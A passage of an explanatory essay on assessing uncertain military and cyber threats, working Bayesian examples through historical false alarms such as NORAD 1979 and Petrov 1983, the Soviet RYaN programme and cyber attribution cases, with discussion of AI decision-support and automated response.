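# Judging and acting on uncertain threats in AI-enabled conflict

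## What a threat assessment is and how it leads to action

A threat assessment is a judgement, based on incomplete evidence, about whether an adversary is at work, who the adversary is and what is likely to happen next. Armed forces make such judgements about aircraft, ships and troop movements, and companies that run banks and power grids make them about intruders in their computer networks. The person who must act on the judgement usually has not seen the evidence. In *AI and expertise*, an essay from the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence, Martin describes intelligence work as a form of delegation in which leaders rely on a service to gather information and interpret it for them, for example by photographing missile sites and recruiting sources. The leaders receive an estimate and must decide what to do with it.

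On the evening of 13 November 2026, guards responded to what an Air Force official called "suspected unauthorized drone activity" at RAF Lakenheath, a base in eastern England that houses the US Air Force's 48th Fighter Wing. Altman's *Suspected Drones Over RAF Lakenheath Just Triggered Security Response* (2026) reported the statement that night and noted that tanker aircraft had been leaving neighbouring RAF Mildenhall all week, amid reports of threats from Iran. Lakenheath was already on the second-highest American alert level and ordered its personnel to take shelter, according to London Business News' *Drone swarm breaches RAF Lakenheath and security services cannot rule out weapons*. Soon afterwards, the Kyiv Independent's *US Air Force responds to suspected drone activity at military base* still described the drones' origin as unknown. Two weeks later, the Financial Times reported that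 US forces had driven off half a dozen drones with counter-drone equipment, that nobody had recovered one, and that Iran was the suspect, according to Cyprus Mail's *US military repelled drones at UK airbase this month, FT reports* (2026). Iran has denied any malign activity in Britain.

Most threat decisions follow the same steps. The first is a signal, such as a sighting, a radar return or a strange login on a power company's network. Someone then judges how likely it is that a hostile operation is under way, even if they never put a number on it. Someone with authority decides whether that probability is high enough to act on, given the consequences of acting and of waiting. The last step is the response, which might be jamming a drone, disconnecting a control system or hitting back.

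The guards at Lakenheath responded to the drones before anyone knew who owned them, which seems reasonable. Driving a drone away from a runway works the same way whoever owns it, and does little harm if the owner turns out to be a hobbyist. A reprisal against Iran would have required knowing who sent the drones, and two weeks later nobody knew.

### Four separate questions

Assessing a threat involves at least four questions: what happened, who did it, what they intend and what they will do next. People often treat these as one question, but the evidence can be good for one and very poor for another.

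It is sometimes clear within hours what happened. When a drone struck RAF Akrotiri, a British base in Cyprus, on the night of 1 March 2026, the impact was evidence of the attack. *Iran conflict 2026* (Jennings, 2026) reports that the base moved civilian residents out and continued flying operations. Sightings are weaker evidence. In November 2024, there were reports of drones at Lakenheath and three other English bases. *Russia “Highly Likely” Behind Drone Incursions Over U.S. Bases In England* (Altman, 2026) describes a public appeal that drew roughly 170 reported sightings, about half of which investigators thought were credible.

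The Ministry of Defence closed its inquiry into the 2024 Lakenheath flights without naming a suspect. More than a year and a half after the flights, the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a London think tank, judged it "highly likely" that the Kremlin had run a drone campaign over Europe. Its case is largely circumstantial, and IISS noted that no European government had publicly attributed a sighting to Russia. Cyber intrusions are also hard to attribute. In November 2026 news broke of an intrusion into an unclassified system used by analysts at the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. IBTimes UK's *CIA Hack Linked to AI Tool the FBI Warned About* reports that the suspected tool is ARTEX, an AI-driven hacking program, and that the attackers are unknown. Anyone could download ARTEX, so knowing the tool does little to narrow the list of suspects.

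Intent is even harder to establish. A wreck or a server log can settle what happened and, with luck, who did it, but not what they intended. A drone over a fighter base may be there to spy, test how the guards react, rehearse an attack or harass the base, and its flight path may look identical in each case. An intruder in a power company's network takes much the same first steps whether the aim is to read email or cut off the power. The adversary has good reason to hide its aim, and may not have settled on one.

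What an adversary will do next is also hard to predict because it depends partly on what the defender does in the meantime. *Escalation Space and Assumptions about Enemy Motivations* (Jones, 1980), a note written for warning analysts at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, lays out the possible steps of a confrontation as rungs on several ladders. Jones argued that analysts cannot pick out the rungs worth watching without assuming something about how the enemy makes decisions, and wanted those assumptions stated openly. In response to the same difficulty, a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) recommends using AI on narrow questions that suit it and leaving people to judge an adversary's intent. People may still misjudge it.

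### Ways of being wrong

A false alarm is a judgement that an attack is happening when none is. Within a few days in November 2026, around the time that the FBI issued a warning about ARTEX, Microsoft 365 went down, the Federal Aviation Administration halted flights nationwide for hours, and customers of several large US banks reported problems. Stanton (2026) reported in *What is ARTEX?* that no evidence had emerged to connect the outages with the program, and that several had ordinary technical causes. Their timing could easily have led people to mistake them for an attack.

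A missed attack is a real attack that nobody recognises as one. Missed attacks are harder to count than false alarms because people don't report attacks they didn't notice. Making a sensor more sensitive usually reduces missed attacks but increases false alarms.

Misidentification includes blaming a real attack on the wrong party and mistaking an object for something else. ACLED's *Europe and Central Asia Overview* (2026) reports that in May 2026, Ukrainian drones heading for Russian oil ports strayed over the Baltic states, where some came down. An air-defence crew that mistook one for a Russian drone would have been right that it was a military drone but wrong about who had sent it and why, which they would need to know to decide how to respond.

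### What one alarm is worth

Suppose an attack on a site has a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening on any given day. This is the base rate, which is how often this kind of event happens, before considering evidence about the present case. A sensor detects 99 percent of attacks and gives a false alarm on 0.1 percent of days without an attack. If the alarm sounds one day, how likely is it that the attack is real?

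Bayes' rule answers this, and it is easiest to use in terms of odds. Odds are the chance that a thing is true divided by the chance that it is false, so a probability of 20 percent is odds of 1 to 4. The rule is:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds come from the base rate. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Converting the posterior odds to a probability gives the posterior probability, which is the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence.

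Here the prior odds are 1 to 99,999. An alarm has a probability of 0.99 on a day with an attack and 0.001 on a day without one, so the likelihood ratio is 0.99 / 0.001 = 990. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives odds of 990 to 99,999, or about 1 to 101, so the chance that the attack is real is about 0.98 percent.

Counting days gives the same result as the formula. Ten million days would contain about 100 attacks. The sensor would catch 99 of them and raise about 10,000 false alarms on the remaining days. So 99 alarms in roughly 10,100, or about 1 percent, are real. It is a mistake to read the sensor's 99 percent detection rate as the chance that an alarm is real.

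The alarm is still very useful because it raises the estimated probability of an attack almost a thousandfold. That is ample reason to check a camera or wake an officer, but not nearly enough to justify shooting at someone.

The result depends heavily on the base rate. If the site is on alert because intelligence indicates a 1 in 100 chance of an attack on a given day, the same alarm from the same sensor gives odds of 990 to 99, a probability of about 91 percent. But an alert can also make guards nervous. If they start reporting every hobby drone and bright planet, so that false alarms come on 1 percent of quiet days, the likelihood ratio drops to 99 and the probability of an attack falls to 50 percent.

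All these numbers are invented. Engineers can measure a sensor's catch rate and false-alarm rate by testing it. Hardly anyone has enough past cases to count for an attack by a state on a particular base, and the base rate of such attacks is itself a judgement. An analyst who puts it at 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 100,000 will get 9 percent from the first example.

### How a response can make things worse

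Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict. *Dangerous Thresholds*, a 2008 RAND study, classifies it by the actor's intent. In deliberate escalation, a combatant knowingly raises the level of violence to gain an advantage, avoid defeat, or send the enemy a signal. In inadvertent escalation, a combatant acts deliberately but does not realize that the act crosses a line in the other side's view. Accidental escalation results from an act that no one in authority intended, such as a pilot bombing the wrong target or straying over a border.

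The study proposes a different remedy for each kind of escalation. Deterrence works on deliberate escalation because it changes what the enemy expects to gain. To prevent inadvertent escalation, each side needs to learn the other's red lines and state its own. Accidents call for training, discipline and clear rules of engagement, the orders that set out when forces may fire. An accident need not lead to escalation. In the same month that Ukrainian drones strayed over the Baltic, a Russian drone hit an apartment building in Romania, a NATO member, and no wider war followed.

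If a government retaliates in kind after a false alarm, it believes it is not escalating, but the other side sees an unprovoked first strike. By RAND's definition, this is inadvertent escalation. It is an awkward case because better knowledge of the enemy's thresholds for escalation would not have prevented it. The government's mistake was about whether an attack had happened.

CSET describes how AI failures can lead to each kind of escalation. Bad information from a badly trained or insecure system can lead to inadvertent escalation. An offensive operation that uses AI, or interferes with an enemy's AI, can cause unforeseen failures that lead to accidental escalation. A state that discovers an intruder in its own AI systems may doubt that its forces will work when it needs them, and may escalate deliberately by moving first if war looks close.

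### Where AI comes in

By late 2026, AI systems do some of the work at every stage from signal to response. The Maven Smart System, which the US government owns and Palantir develops, sorts and combines drone video, satellite images, maps and intelligence reports for commanders and analysts. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that officials say they used it to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in Iran in the first 96 hours of Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign of 2026, or about one target every three minutes. The Pentagon's chief AI officer later gave a figure of 13,000 targets in 38 days, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026), and the number of users doubled over the year. Both target figures measure output, not how many targets the analysts identified correctly.

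AI has also begun to write the assessments. In April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said the agency had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time (Defense One, *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*, 2026). AI "coworkers" are to help draft key judgements in the coming years, though Ellis said they would not do the analysts' thinking. That may be hard to ensure, since an analyst who edits a draft starts from its conclusion.

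Later in the process, software recommends targets. In June, *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026) covered one such tool, which is built on AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps on their own. AI also steers weapons. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict*, a paper from a Harvard study group, calls the war in Ukraine the most visible example of AI and autonomous weapons on a battlefield. It defines lethal autonomous weapons as those designed to identify, select and engage targets without real-time human supervision.

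Attackers use AI to run cyber operations. An FBI text reprinted in Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026) describes ARTEX, a platform that uses a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to automate a break-in from scouting the network to stealing the data. Since August 2026, its users have targeted defence, energy and government organisations, among others. Some intrusions went from first targeting to privileged access, roughly an administrator's powers, in under three hours. In those cases, a defender who took a day to assess the first signal would finish long after the attacker had gained that access.

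### Decision support and automated response

Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”*, distinguish two ways AI could enter a state's decision to use force. A decision-support system gathers or interprets information, or recommends a course of action, and a person formally decides. In automated self-defence, the machine both works out a response, for instance to a cyber attack, and carries it out, so a government could in effect have delegated the start of a war.

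The line is clear in principle, but time pressure can erase it. The University of Pennsylvania's Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law imagines an AI system that warns of Russian tanks crossing the Suwalki Gap, the strip of land where Poland meets Lithuania, and proposes several defensive options. The commander has only minutes and no way to check the warning, and may simply follow the system's recommendation. This is a thought experiment without data, but the sensor example lends it some support. An officer with three minutes has little chance of working out whether this alarm is the one in a hundred that is real.

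Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main rule on lethal autonomy, covers weapons systems but not software that analyses intelligence, generates target recommendations or ranks courses of action. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue in *AI Decision Support Systems* that such software already shapes lethal decisions, and that it has escaped scrutiny because officials presume that a person at the end of the process is enough of a safeguard.

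Many automated responses to threats involve no weapons. Constantin (2026) reports in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* that the FBI wants organisations to contain AI-run intrusions automatically but keep human sign-off on payments. This division makes sense because the two actions do different amounts of harm when the alarm is false. An engineer can quickly reconnect an isolated computer, so a company might accept a hundred needless disconnections for every real intruder. It could not accept that error rate for payments that have cleared, and neither could an army for strikes.

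## Listing the possible explanations and weighing the evidence

The sensor example weighed an attack against everything else, but "everything else" includes many explanations, and evidence that rules out one may have no bearing on another. Between January 1979 and June 1980, four alarms at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for missiles and bombers, were serious enough for a conference of senior officers. Hart and Goldwater (1980) listed the causes for the Senate in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*. A radar had picked up an old rocket body falling out of orbit. Simulated attack data had got into the live computers. Soviet forces had launched four missiles in training. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a GAO audit for Congress, reports that one of these missiles flew a path that appeared to end in the United States. A chip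 had also failed in a communications computer.

An analyst facing an alarm first lists every possible explanation for it. The list should include an attack by the expected adversary, an attack by a third party, an accident, an exercise by either side, a fault in the equipment and no event at all. It should also include an entry for causes nobody has thought of, because leaving an explanation out gives it a probability of zero, and under Bayes' rule no evidence can then raise it. The analyst then gives each explanation a base rate and estimates how probable each piece of evidence would be if that explanation were true.

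The last step is to check that the pieces of evidence are independent. For this purpose, two sensors are independent if a false alarm from one doesn't make a false alarm from the other more likely, and the same is true of detections.

The guarded site described earlier has 99 real alarms and roughly 10,000 false ones in ten million days. Suppose that faults and weather cause 6,000 of the false alarms, friendly exercises cause 3,000 and hobby drones cause 1,000. When the alarm sounds, a guard checks a camera and sees a small aircraft. The camera would show a small aircraft in 90 percent of alarms caused by attacks or hobby drones, 50 percent of those caused by exercises and 1 percent of those caused by faults or weather. The guard then phones the exercise office, which has nothing scheduled. Units forget to register 2 percent of their exercises, so the call does not quite rule out an exercise.

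| Cause of the alarm | Alarms in ten million days | Of these, camera shows an aircraft | Of these, no exercise scheduled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 99 | 89 | 89 |
| Hobby drone | 1,000 | 900 | 900 |
| Friendly exercise | 3,000 | 1,500 | 30 |
| Fault or weather | 6,000 | 60 | 60 |
| Probability of attack | 1% | 3.5% | 8% |

The phone call more than doubled the probability of an attack, even though the guard learned nothing about any enemy from it. Hobbyists now account for 83 percent of the remaining cases. The camera is equally likely to show an aircraft whether an attacker or a hobbyist is flying it, so more footage of the same kind won't help tell them apart. The guard needs evidence that is more likely with one than with the other.

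### When two sensors count as one

Suppose the site has a second sensor, independent of the first and just as accurate, and both go off. The first alarm gave odds of 990 to 99,999. Multiplying by 990 again gives odds of about 9.8 to 1, so the probability of an attack rises from 1 percent to about 91 percent.

If the "second sensor" is a second screen fed by the first, it lights up whenever the first does, whether or not there is an attack. Its likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the probability of an attack stays at 1 percent.

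Most real pairs of sensors fall in between. Suppose that one in ten of the first sensor's false alarms comes from something, such as a thunderstorm, that also sets off the second. The likelihood ratio of the second alarm then drops from 990 to about 10, and the probability of an attack is only 9 percent. Even if the two sensors share just one false alarm in a hundred, the probability is 47 percent, compared with 91 percent for independent sensors. Engineers can't detect this overlap by testing each sensor separately, because each one still has a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent.

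A sensor's silence is also evidence. If the first sensor goes off and an independent second one does not, the silence has a likelihood ratio of about 1 to 100, and the probability of an attack falls to about 1 in 10,000.

The American missile-warning system uses two kinds of sensor for this reason. Satellites detect the heat of a burning rocket motor, and ground radars track the missile itself. Hart and Goldwater noted that other things in the atmosphere and on the ground can look like a rocket motor in infrared. Few of those would also appear on radar as an object flying toward North America.

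### The NORAD alarm of November 1979

In the early hours of 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, at the bomber command in Nebraska and at the Pentagon showed a large Soviet missile attack. American officials had long thought an attack without a preceding crisis was unlikely, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). The warning system's record also suggested that a real attack was unlikely. Over the 18 months that Hart and Goldwater studied, officers held 147 conferences on detections that might have threatened North America, and none turned out to be an attack. A statistical rule of thumb, which divides three by the number of cases, still puts the upper limit on the chance of a real attack at about 2 percent, provided that the next case resembles the earlier ones.

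The display at NORAD showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. Within a minute, officers noticed that the satellites and radars were working normally and showed no launches. They concluded in less than six minutes that the attack was not real, as Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter in a memo included in Odom, Brzezinski and Brown's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). By then, ten fighters and the president's airborne command post had taken off, though the president was not aboard.

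The three sets of screens that agreed that night all showed output from the same NORAD computers, so they amounted to one piece of evidence. The officers could find the mistake because some sensors also sent their data to the command posts without going through those computers. Robert Gates, later CIA director, recounted that Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, got a call about 250 missiles and then a second about 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from phoning President Carter when a third call told him that the other warning systems had detected nothing. Gates heard this from Brzezinski, and the numbers don't match Brown's. If the story is right, though, the second call sounded like confirmation but was probably another reading of the same display.

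According to the National Security Archive, software for testing NORAD's computers with a simulated attack had somehow reached the live display. Newspapers reported that somebody had loaded a training tape by mistake, which the Archive calls a distortion. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that the exact failure could not be reproduced. NORAD afterwards moved its software testing to a separate site.

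In June 1980 the faulty chip began replacing zeros with twos in the routine messages that NORAD sent to other command posts. Bomber crews started their engines. The officers on duty soon rejected the warning because no sensor had detected a launch, the numbers followed no sensible pattern and they differed between command posts. Hart and Goldwater thought that the people in the system had done their job. They also asked whether those people could have recognised a real attack if stray data had come just before it, which could not be determined from the June incidents.

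The political scientist Scott Sagan has argued that such alarms could have turned out worse during a crisis, or if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the time. In the sensor example, one alarm and one silent sensor leave a 1 in 10,000 chance of attack when the base rate is 1 in 100,000, but a 9 percent chance when a crisis raises the base rate to 1 in 100.

AI could make copied evidence harder to spot. Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order* describes a hypothetical exercise in which one AI assistant summarises a fictional missile strike, a second turns the summary into a briefing, and a third retrieves the briefing and recommends an urgent response. The "exercise" label is lost along the way, leaving an officer with three documents that agree but all come from one invented event. It proposes attaching the label permanently to the data, and deliberately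 removing it during exercises to see what goes undetected.

### Petrov and the five missiles

On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a Soviet bunker when the satellite warning system reported an American missile launch, and then four more. Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier, killing 269 people, so a Soviet officer had more reason than usual to think war was possible.

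Petrov judged the alarm false. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve hundreds or thousands of missiles, according to Arab News. RFE/RL reports that he also distrusted the newly installed system and that ground radars had not confirmed the launches. Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* says he decided in less than five minutes, largely on a guess.

It was a good guess, and the number of missiles was probably the strongest evidence for it. Suppose that 1 in 100 American first strikes would open with five missiles or fewer, while half of the system's false alarms would show so few. Such a report would then be 50 times as likely in a false alarm as in a real first strike. Podvig (2002), in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, found that the Soviet system could detect a massive attack but was unreliable for individual launches, which makes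 a report of a handful of missiles even more suspicious. The five reported launches were also not independent detections. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had fooled the system, and after that, further launches from the same source added very little evidence of an attack.

The radars' silence was weaker evidence of a false alarm than it seems. A missile from the United States takes about half an hour to arrive. The Soviet border radars of the period gave roughly 13 minutes' warning, according to *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board's review of American intelligence on the Soviet Union. On those figures, the radars would not have detected a missile until about 17 minutes after launch. When Petrov decided, they would have shown nothing whether or not missiles were on the way, so their silence had a likelihood ratio close to 1.

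His reasoning also assumed that an American first strike would involve many missiles. Soviet leaders feared a sudden strike designed to kill them before they could retaliate, and that might take fewer. If the Americans had planned such a strike, seeing only five missiles would have been much less reassuring.

Nobody can know whether Petrov prevented a nuclear war, though many accounts say he did. He thought nobody would have questioned his report if he had passed the warning on as real. But the alert had already gone automatically to the general staff, and Hendrickx, in *EKS*, a history of Russia's warning satellites, thinks someone higher up could well have called it off.

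### RYaN

The KGB, the Soviet intelligence and security service, wanted to detect an American first strike before any missile left the ground. Its programme for this, RYaN (from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack"), combined a computer model with a worldwide network of agents who watched for warning signs.

The model used 40,000 weighted facts about economics, politics and military forces, rather than signs of an attack, to score Soviet power on a scale where American power was always 100. Its designers thought the Soviet Union would be safe at 60 and dangerously inferior below 40. By 1984 the score was 45. About 200 KGB employees kept the data up to date, and the results reportedly went to the Politburo once a month. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board could not establish how much the results influenced the Politburo's decisions, but pointed out that most of the top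 Soviet leaders had trained as engineers and may have found a number persuasive.

KGB analysts assumed that the United States might attack if it ever gained decisive superiority, and the model could not test that assumption. The Soviet economy would have been in much the same state whether or not Washington was planning a strike, so a score of 45 was little evidence either way. The score mattered only if superiority made an attack likely. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 and did not attack the Soviet Union, which counts against that idea.

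The agents had a different problem, because they were watching for so many signs that some were likely to appear in an ordinary week. In *Forecasting Nuclear War*, Schaefer, Jones and Fischer describe a catalogue of 292 indicators, some concerning the White House parking lot. Earlier instructions told officers in London to monitor blood banks and the heads of churches and banks. East Germany's security service, the Stasi, estimated that it could cover 226 of the indicators to some degree. If each of those appeared in 5 percent of ordinary weeks, there would be an average of about 11 warning signs in an ordinary week.

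Officers abroad also had to report alarming information that they didn't believe. The reports alarmed Moscow, which asked for more, according to Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who was secretly working against it. If an officer would file the same report whether or not the threat was real, the report is almost no evidence of a threat, however frightening it is.

In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in which staff rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. The exercise and the larger manoeuvres around it involved flying in many troops, wearing protective suits and using a new message format for nuclear orders, all of which resembled items in the RYaN catalogue. An analyst who treated these signs as separate warnings would have counted one exercise several times. Most of them were also about as likely in an exercise as in real preparations, because the exercise rehearsed a nuclear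 war.

Soviet air forces in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert. The American officers running the exercise did nothing in response. The board considered this correct but attributed it to instinct, because nobody had told the officers what the Soviet activity might mean. In October, the month before the exercise, KGB foreign intelligence chief Vladimir Kryuchkov had said that there were "thousands of characteristics" to study and no settled place for a centre to assess them, according to a document in the Wilson Center Digital Archive.

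Historians still disagree about how dangerous the episode was. Fischer (1997), writing for the CIA, concluded that genuine fear was closer to the truth than propaganda.

American analysts settled too early on one explanation for Soviet talk of war. In two formal estimates in 1984, they dismissed it as propaganda. The board thought they should have set out at least three possibilities: the Soviet leaders were trying to stop new American weapons, they were exaggerating the threat for domestic reasons, or they were really afraid. It wanted the analysts to give each possibility a rough probability, even one as loose as "two to one", and explain the risk of wrongly rejecting it. The board had evidence that arrived after 1984, but the analysts could have set out the three possibilities without it.

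### Evidence that an adversary can fake or hide

Unlike a cloud mistaken for a missile, an adversary can mislead on purpose. If it knows which signs the other side is watching, it can hide them, or produce them when no attack is coming. Likelihood ratios based on past cases then become unreliable.

Suppose a certain kind of radio traffic has come before 80 percent of attacks and appears in 2 percent of quiet weeks. Hearing it multiplies the odds of an attack by 40, which is the likelihood ratio. If the adversary finds out and suppresses the traffic so that it comes before only 10 percent of attacks, the ratio falls to 5. If the adversary also broadcasts fake traffic in 20 percent of quiet weeks, the ratio falls to 0.5, and hearing the traffic becomes mild evidence that no attack is coming. A defender still using the old figure of 40 would then overestimate the odds of an attack by a factor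 of 80.

*Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem* (Wolf, 1984) records that in August 1984 the KGB's General Lev Shapkin warned his East German colleagues about being deceived by indicators. About a third of NATO's nuclear forces were always at high readiness, so an attack would not necessarily trigger every indicator on the list. Shapkin wanted to keep only the indicators of steps that an attacker could not skip.

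This makes hiding an attack harder, but it doesn't solve the problem of false alarms. A surprise attack requires missile crews on duty, but they are on duty every other day of the year too. Seeing a sign that every attack requires may therefore not be evidence of an attack, even though its absence is strong evidence against one. A useful alarm needs a sign that an attacker cannot avoid and that rarely appears otherwise, and there may be few such signs.

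Keeping the list secret helps for a while. The KGB gave its officers abroad individual tasks instead of the full catalogue, but Gordievsky still revealed the programme. False evidence can also reach an adversary unintentionally. The FBI found that in some double-agent operations, American agencies had handed over material that could suggest plans for a pre-emptive attack. To a KGB analyst, that would have looked like independent support for the signs from Able Archer. Cyber operations make it easier to fake evidence deliberately, since an intruder can copy another group's tools.

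### Do probabilities make sense in war?

All of these calculations need base rates, and some scholars doubt that war offers any useful ones. *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom* (Renic, 2026) considers whether AI could estimate how likely a war is to succeed or a limited strike is to escalate. Renic argues that wars differ too much for reliable comparison, and that will, morale and luck are hard to measure. "Success" can also mean different things. For Ukraine, it could mean recovering Crimea or surviving as an independent state. In Vietnam, American officials relied on body counts and other statistics while misjudging how long their opponents would keep fighting. Renic is more worried that a percentage makes a moral and political question look like a technical one.

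Two other works raise the same objection. In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay argue that machine prediction needs good data and clear human judgement about goals, and that both are often lacking in war. In *Radical Uncertainty* (2020), the economists John Kay and Mervyn King argue that probabilities suit games of chance and stable, repeated processes but mislead people when nobody can list the possible outcomes. They recommend that decision-makers start by asking what is going on.

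The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman gives the main reply in *War and Chance* (2019). A leader who orders a strike, or decides to wait, is already acting on an estimate of how likely various things are, even if no one states it as a number. Leaving the number out makes it harder for colleagues to challenge the estimate, and for anyone to check later how often such estimates came true.

The two sides are closer than this suggests. Renic concedes that AI can help to gather and sort data, and that human leaders have a dismal record of predicting wars. In 2022, for example, many experts expected Ukraine to collapse within days. Goldfarb and Lindsay accept that machine prediction can work well on routine tasks with plentiful data, and Kay and King accept the use of probabilities in insurance. On the other side, Friedman treats probabilities as subjective judgements, which a single outcome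 can rarely prove right or wrong.

Supporters of Bayes' rule can also be harsh critics of current practice. *Rethinking Risk in Great Power Competition*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends Bayesian updating for American defence planning. It argues that planners now turn intuitions into percentages that give a false impression of rigour, and that they treat risks in different regions as independent when a war in one may change the danger in another. The planners' lowest band of likelihood runs from about 0 to 20 percent. For the guarded site, base rates of 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 5 would both fall within that band, but after a single alarm the chance of attack would be 1 percent with the first and 99.6 percent with the second.

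One way to handle a doubtful base rate is to try several and see whether the answer changes. If the true figure for the site could be anywhere from 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000, one alarm puts the chance of an attack between 0.1 and 9 percent, so an attack is still unlikely whichever figure is right. Two independent alarms put the chance between 50 and 99 percent, which is much less help to a commander deciding whether to shoot. Renic's objection has far more force when the uncertainty is about a government's willingness to retaliate, because nobody can test that the way engineers test a sensor.

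## Working out who is behind a cyber operation

Unlike the officers at NORAD, who had to decide whether an attack was happening at all, an analyst who finds an intruder in a government network usually knows that somebody broke in and has to work out who. Attribution is the judgement of who carried out an operation and on whose orders. A government that gets it wrong may retaliate against a country that wasn't involved. Doubt about attribution also weakens deterrence, because an intruder who expects someone else to get the blame has less to fear.

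### A machine, a group and a government

Analysts have to identify the machines an intruder used, the people who operated them and the government, if any, that gave the orders. Evidence that identifies one of these may be little help in identifying the others.

In February 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq, someone broke into unclassified American military computers. Some of the connections came through an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates, and officials suspected Iraq. John Hamre, the deputy defence secretary, called the intrusions the most organised and systematic attack the Pentagon had seen. Investigators code-named them Solar Sunrise and within weeks traced them to two teenagers in California and an 18-year-old Israeli who had been coaching them.

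The connections did come through the Emirates, but the teenagers could have routed them through almost any country, so the route was weak evidence of where the intruders lived. They had also used a known flaw in the Solaris operating system, for which a fix was already available, so the break-ins did not require a state's resources. The crisis made an Iraqi operation more likely than usual, so officials were right to raise their prior for Iraq. But an official who then cited the timing of the intrusions as further evidence would have counted the crisis twice.

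Names such as APT28 (for "advanced persistent threat") are labels that analysts give to a series of intrusions that look like the work of the same people. Even when analysts identify the right group, they may not know whose orders it was following. *Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026) describes APT41 as a Chinese state-sponsored group that both spies and steals for profit, so an analyst who correctly blames APT41 for a break-in still has to work out whether the Chinese government wanted it. Governments can also tolerate or encourage hackers without directing them. Jason Healey's *Beyond Attribution* (2012) sets out ten degrees of state responsibility, ranging from governments that forbid an attack and try to stop it to governments that carry it out with their own forces.

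Attributing a cyber operation to a government takes several uncertain judgments, and the conclusion is less certain than any one of them. Suppose an analyst is 95 percent sure which machines the intruder controlled. If that is right, the analyst is 80 percent sure which group operated them, and if that is also right, 85 percent sure that the group acted on government orders. The chance that all three judgments are correct is 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.85, or about 65 percent.

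### The evidence and how to forge it

Malicious software often contains distinctive code, and an analyst who has seen the code before may recognise who wrote it. But the author may not be the attacker, because other people can obtain the code and reuse it. The National Security Agency (NSA), which collects signals intelligence for the United States, developed EternalBlue, a way of breaking into Windows computers. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it in April 2017. Within three months, North Korean hackers had used it in the WannaCry ransomware, and Russian military hackers had used it in NotPetya, a destructive program that spread from Ukraine. An analyst who attributed both attacks to the maker of EternalBlue would have wrongly blamed the United States.

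An intruder also needs infrastructure, meaning servers, web domains and accounts to work from. Faking this takes more effort than copying a tool, but an intruder can rent it or take over someone else's. In 2019, British and American agencies reported that Turla, a group widely believed to be Russian, had broken into Iranian hackers' systems and used their servers and tools against new victims.

Habits of work include the order in which intruders do things, the hours they keep and the language of their notes. Security researchers publish catalogues of these habits. The best known is MITRE ATT&CK, a public database that lists the techniques of each known group. Some habits are easy to fake. An intruder can change the date on a file or add a few words of Russian in minutes. Imitating another group's whole way of working for months used to be much harder, because people slip back into their own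 habits.

The choice of target is harder to disguise, since the intruder usually wants something from it. For example, a spy posing as a thief still has to read the diplomatic cables they are after. But several governments may want the same cables, so the target can narrow the list of suspects without identifying the culprit.

Secret intelligence can be much stronger evidence. According to the newspaper de Volkskrant, Dutch intelligence got into the network of the Russian group Cozy Bear in 2014, and into a security camera that showed who entered the room where the hackers worked. That would be very hard for another country to fake. But a government usually can't publish such evidence without losing access to the source, so everyone else has to take its word. An adversary who discovers the spying can also feed the government false material.

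### The 2018 Winter Olympics

On 9 February 2018, during the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, malicious software knocked out the Games' website and Wi-Fi and stopped some spectators from printing their tickets. Researchers soon found similarities between the software and the work of North Korean and Chinese groups. The most striking was in a hidden header, a record that Microsoft's programming tools leave in the software they build. It exactly matched the header in a program by Lazarus, a North Korean group.

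Researchers at the security company Kaspersky then noticed that the header described older tools than those used to build the Olympic program. Somebody had copied the header from Lazarus. The attack was a false flag, an operation made to look like someone else's work.

A genuine Lazarus header would have been strong evidence of North Korean involvement, but a forged one was evidence against it, because Lazarus had no need to forge its own header unless it was attempting a double bluff. The forgery didn't show who was responsible, though, since any competent programmer could have copied the header.

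Michael Matonis, then a researcher at the security company FireEye, examined the attack's infrastructure instead. Andy Greenberg's *Sandworm* (2019) recounts how Matonis started with booby-trapped documents connected with the attack and traced the servers behind them to a web domain. The FBI had listed that domain in a warning about intrusions into American state election boards in 2016, which American prosecutors blamed on the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. Someone who wanted to frame the GRU in 2018 could copy its code, but could not plant the domain in intrusions that had already happened two years earlier.

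About two weeks after the ceremony, American officials anonymously told the *Washington Post* that the GRU was responsible. Prosecutors charged six of its officers in October 2020. A government that wanted to respond during the Games would have had to rely on secret intelligence, because the public evidence then pointed to three different countries.

### A worked example

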